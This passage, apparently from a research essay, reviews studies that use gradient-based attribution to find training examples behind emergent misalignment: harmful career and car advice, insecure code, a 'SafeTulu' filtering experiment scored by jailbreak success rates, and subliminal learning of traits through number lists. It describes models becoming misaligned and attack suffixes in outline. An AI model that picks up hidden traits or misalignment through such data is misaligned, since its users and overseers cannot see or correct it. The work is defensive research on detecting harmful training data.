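Paulo and colleagues tried to find out what makes an example influential. They had a language model rate each piece of advice for how wrong, harmful, subtle and overconfident it was, and how vulnerable the user seemed. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence. Choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence did. They conclude that they can't yet convincingly explain why some examples matter more.

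The two ends of the ranking do look different, though. In one of the most influential examples, a programmer who wants to work in DevOps, which involves running software systems, gets advice to study only the languages used to lay out web pages. In another, the advice is to explain a career break by claiming to have been an undercover spy. Near the bottom, an experienced engineer asks for an advanced course and gets a recommendation for a beginners' one. The influential advice is absurd, while much of the rest is merely poor, so a person could probably learn to sort new examples by this difference.

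A text encoder might be able to learn it too. Paulo and colleagues didn't test an encoder or BM25, and they note that better measures of harmfulness than WildGuard may exist. Their result is strong evidence that influence scores find consequential examples, but weaker evidence that the text alone could not have revealed them.

### Different models, different causes

Models' disagreement about which examples are most influential is harder to explain by text alone. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten more Qwen and Llama models. In every case, removing the most influential 20% of examples left a less misaligned model than removing the least influential 20%. On the car advice dataset, though, the rank correlations between most models' influence scores were 0.3 to 0.6, and on the other two datasets some were negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated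 at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between training runs explains only part of the disagreement.

Retraining confirmed that the differences mattered. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores from a Qwen or Llama model, the effect was usually in the right direction but smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also generally did best with their own scores. Models from the same family didn't clearly have more in common than models from different families.

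If two models learn misalignment from different examples, a fixed ranking of the training texts, such as WildGuard's, can't be the best explanation for both. However, the queries came from each model's own answers, which also differ. BM25, a text encoder or RepSim would also rank the examples differently for each model if it used those answers as queries. Running all three on those answers would show how much of the model-specific information comes from the gradients.

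### Gradients as a filter for a large dataset

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, October 2026) starts with the original insecure-code data. Its method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses gradients as LoRIF does but leaves out the curvature correction and uses only the model's last four blocks of layers. The paper tests whether the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers are more similar to those of 6,000 insecure programs than to those of 6,000 matching secure programs.

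| Model that supplies the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After it | After it, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance. The scores changed with training while the program texts stayed the same, so for Mistral the separation depends on what the model had learned. The evidence from Qwen is much weaker. Using Qwen's gradients with Mistral's harmful answers gave an AUC well below 0.5, so the secure programs usually got the higher scores.

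This part of the study is also the weak kind of test, since it separates a bad dataset from a good one. A tool that scans code for security flaws might separate them better, even though it doesn't measure anything about harmful conversation. Training on insecure code makes a model better at predicting insecure code, which changes the gradients whether or not the model becomes harmful. Scoring the same programs against the model's harmless answers would help rule out this change as the explanation. Reddy and colleagues didn't retrain any models for this part.

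Reddy and colleagues' larger experiment used Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. It contains little overtly harmful text, but fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals. They scored every example by the similarity of its gradient to those of 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the highest-scoring 20%, called the rest SafeTulu, and fine-tuned four models on it with three random seeds each.

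The table shows how often an attack succeeded against each model. The attack adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The language-model judge rated every example for safety from 0 to 5. The earlier gradient method, from He and colleagues, scores an example by its similarity to harmful responses minus its similarity to safe ones.

| Removed from Tulu 3 | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
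|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Language-model judge's 20% | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Earlier gradient method's 20% | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SimpleLoRIF's 20% | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SimpleLoRIF's selection gave the lowest attack rate for every model, with standard errors between 0.3 and 2.4 points. It also did best against a more natural attack spread over several turns of conversation, though by smaller margins. The models' general abilities stayed about the same. The comparison with random removal makes these results good evidence that the removed examples, as a group, had weakened the models' safety.

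The comparison with the judge is less informative than it looks, because the judge seems to have run out of examples to flag. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of almost every maths, coding and science subset. That would happen if it gave nearly all of those examples the same score and the rest of the quota was filled at random, which is how Reddy and colleagues broke ties. If so, the judge itself picked out only about 5% of the dataset, and most of the 20% it removed was random. When each method removed 10% of the data for Llama 3.2 1B, the attack succeeded 35.0% of the time after the judge's filtering and 33.7% after SimpleLoRIF's, a difference well within the error. SimpleLoRIF's advantage is that it can keep ranking examples after the obviously unsafe ones are gone.

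Reddy and colleagues did not include BM25 or a text encoder. An encoder could rank all 939,343 examples by their similarity to the same unsafe responses, without the ties that weakened the judge. This comparison would be especially useful because the gradients came from a small, separate model, Qwen 3 0.6B, rather than from the four models in the table. The scores therefore reflect something that carries over between models, which might also be visible in the text.

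The removed examples include about 40% of two subsets of safety training data. One removed example is a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography, and refusals misled gradient-based methods in DATE-LM in the same way. SafeTulu was safer overall, but keeping the removed safety examples might have made it safer still.

Other patterns are more surprising. In one maths subset, examples with Python error messages were 1.71 times as common among the removed data as among the rest. Reddy and colleagues also noticed many word problems solved by simple arithmetic. They stress that these are correlations. Removing only the examples with error messages and retraining would directly test whether those examples have a causal effect.

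### When the text shows no trace of the trait

Even insecure code is visibly bad, but the training data in subliminal learning lacks that clue. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They gave one model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned another copy of the same original model on those lists, it came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different original models.

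BM25 gives every list of numbers a score of zero for the query "owl", because none of them contains the word. A text encoder could distinguish the lists from ordinary prose, but it has no obvious way to distinguish an owl-lover's lists from other lists of numbers.

Gradients might do better, for a mathematical reason. Suppose both models start from the parameters θ, and the trait moves the first model to θ + Δ, where Δ is small. Let J(x) describe how the outputs for a prompt x change with the parameters. The two models' outputs then differ by about J(x)Δ. If the second model takes a training step with learning rate η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters move by η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The inner product of this step with Δ is

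η × |J(x)Δ|²

which is never negative. Copying the first model on any prompt, even one about numbers, therefore moves the second model towards the trait or at least not away from it. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. The argument needs both models to start from the same θ, which fits the finding that the effect depends on a shared origin.

This makes subliminal learning an unusually clean test for attribution. Researchers could mix lists from an owl-loving model with lists from an ordinary copy, fine-tune on the mixture and test whether each method can separate them. BM25 and text encoders should do little better than chance, so a method that clearly succeeded would have to be using information from the model. None of the three 2026 studies of unsafe behaviour above ran such a test.

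Attribution could still work poorly on individual lists. If every list shifts the model slightly in the same direction, no small set of examples is responsible, and removing the top-ranked 20% may have no more effect than removing a random 20% of the lists from the owl-loving model. The correct explanation would then be the source of the whole batch.

### What would count as an explanation

Suppose a company finds that its fine-tuned model gives dangerous advice, and an attribution method identifies 500 training examples as the cause. To test this, the company should remove those examples and retrain with several seeds. If the method beats the alternatives, dangerous advice should become rarer than it does after removing 500 examples chosen by BM25, a text encoder or a safety classifier. It should also become rarer than it does after removing 500 random examples of the same suspicious kind.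 Otherwise, the test shows only that the method can find examples of that kind.

The improvement should extend to prompts that were not used in the scoring. The model should also keep its other abilities, since it may be safer only because it has learned less. If other examples in the data teach the same behaviour, removing the 500 can fail to stop it even when the method identified them correctly. The company should therefore also train a model on a clean dataset with the 500 examples added and check whether the behaviour appears.

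If the examples passed all these tests, researchers would be justified in saying that they caused the behaviour. To learn why, researchers would need one more experiment that changes only the suspected feature. For instance, they could rewrite the absurd career advice so that it sounded reasonable but was equally wrong. If the misalignment then disappeared, absurdity would be part of the explanation.

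Paulo and colleagues come closest to this standard. They retrained 12 times per selection, compared influence with random removal and a classifier within data that was all bad, and trained on the selected examples alone. When they computed the scores from only half the evaluation questions, the results on the full set were about the same. They didn't compare influence with text search or an encoder, and they haven't identified the feature that matters.

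There is still a good case for using attribution before anyone meets the full standard. A developer who wants a safer model needs a filter that works, even if nobody can explain why, and SafeTulu's comparison with random removal is enough for that purpose. An investigator with a million examples and no idea where to look can start with a ranking, which SimpleLoRIF produces in about an hour on eight processors. Ruling out a wrong lead then takes a few fine-tuning runs. For pretraining data, where retraining the full model is too expensive, a ranking can at least suggest hypotheses to test on smaller models.

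Using a low score as proof that data is safe is much riskier. Models trained only on the examples that Paulo and colleagues' scores ranked lowest still became misaligned. Deleting every high-scoring example is also risky, because some may be refusals that keep a model safe, so somebody should read a sample first.
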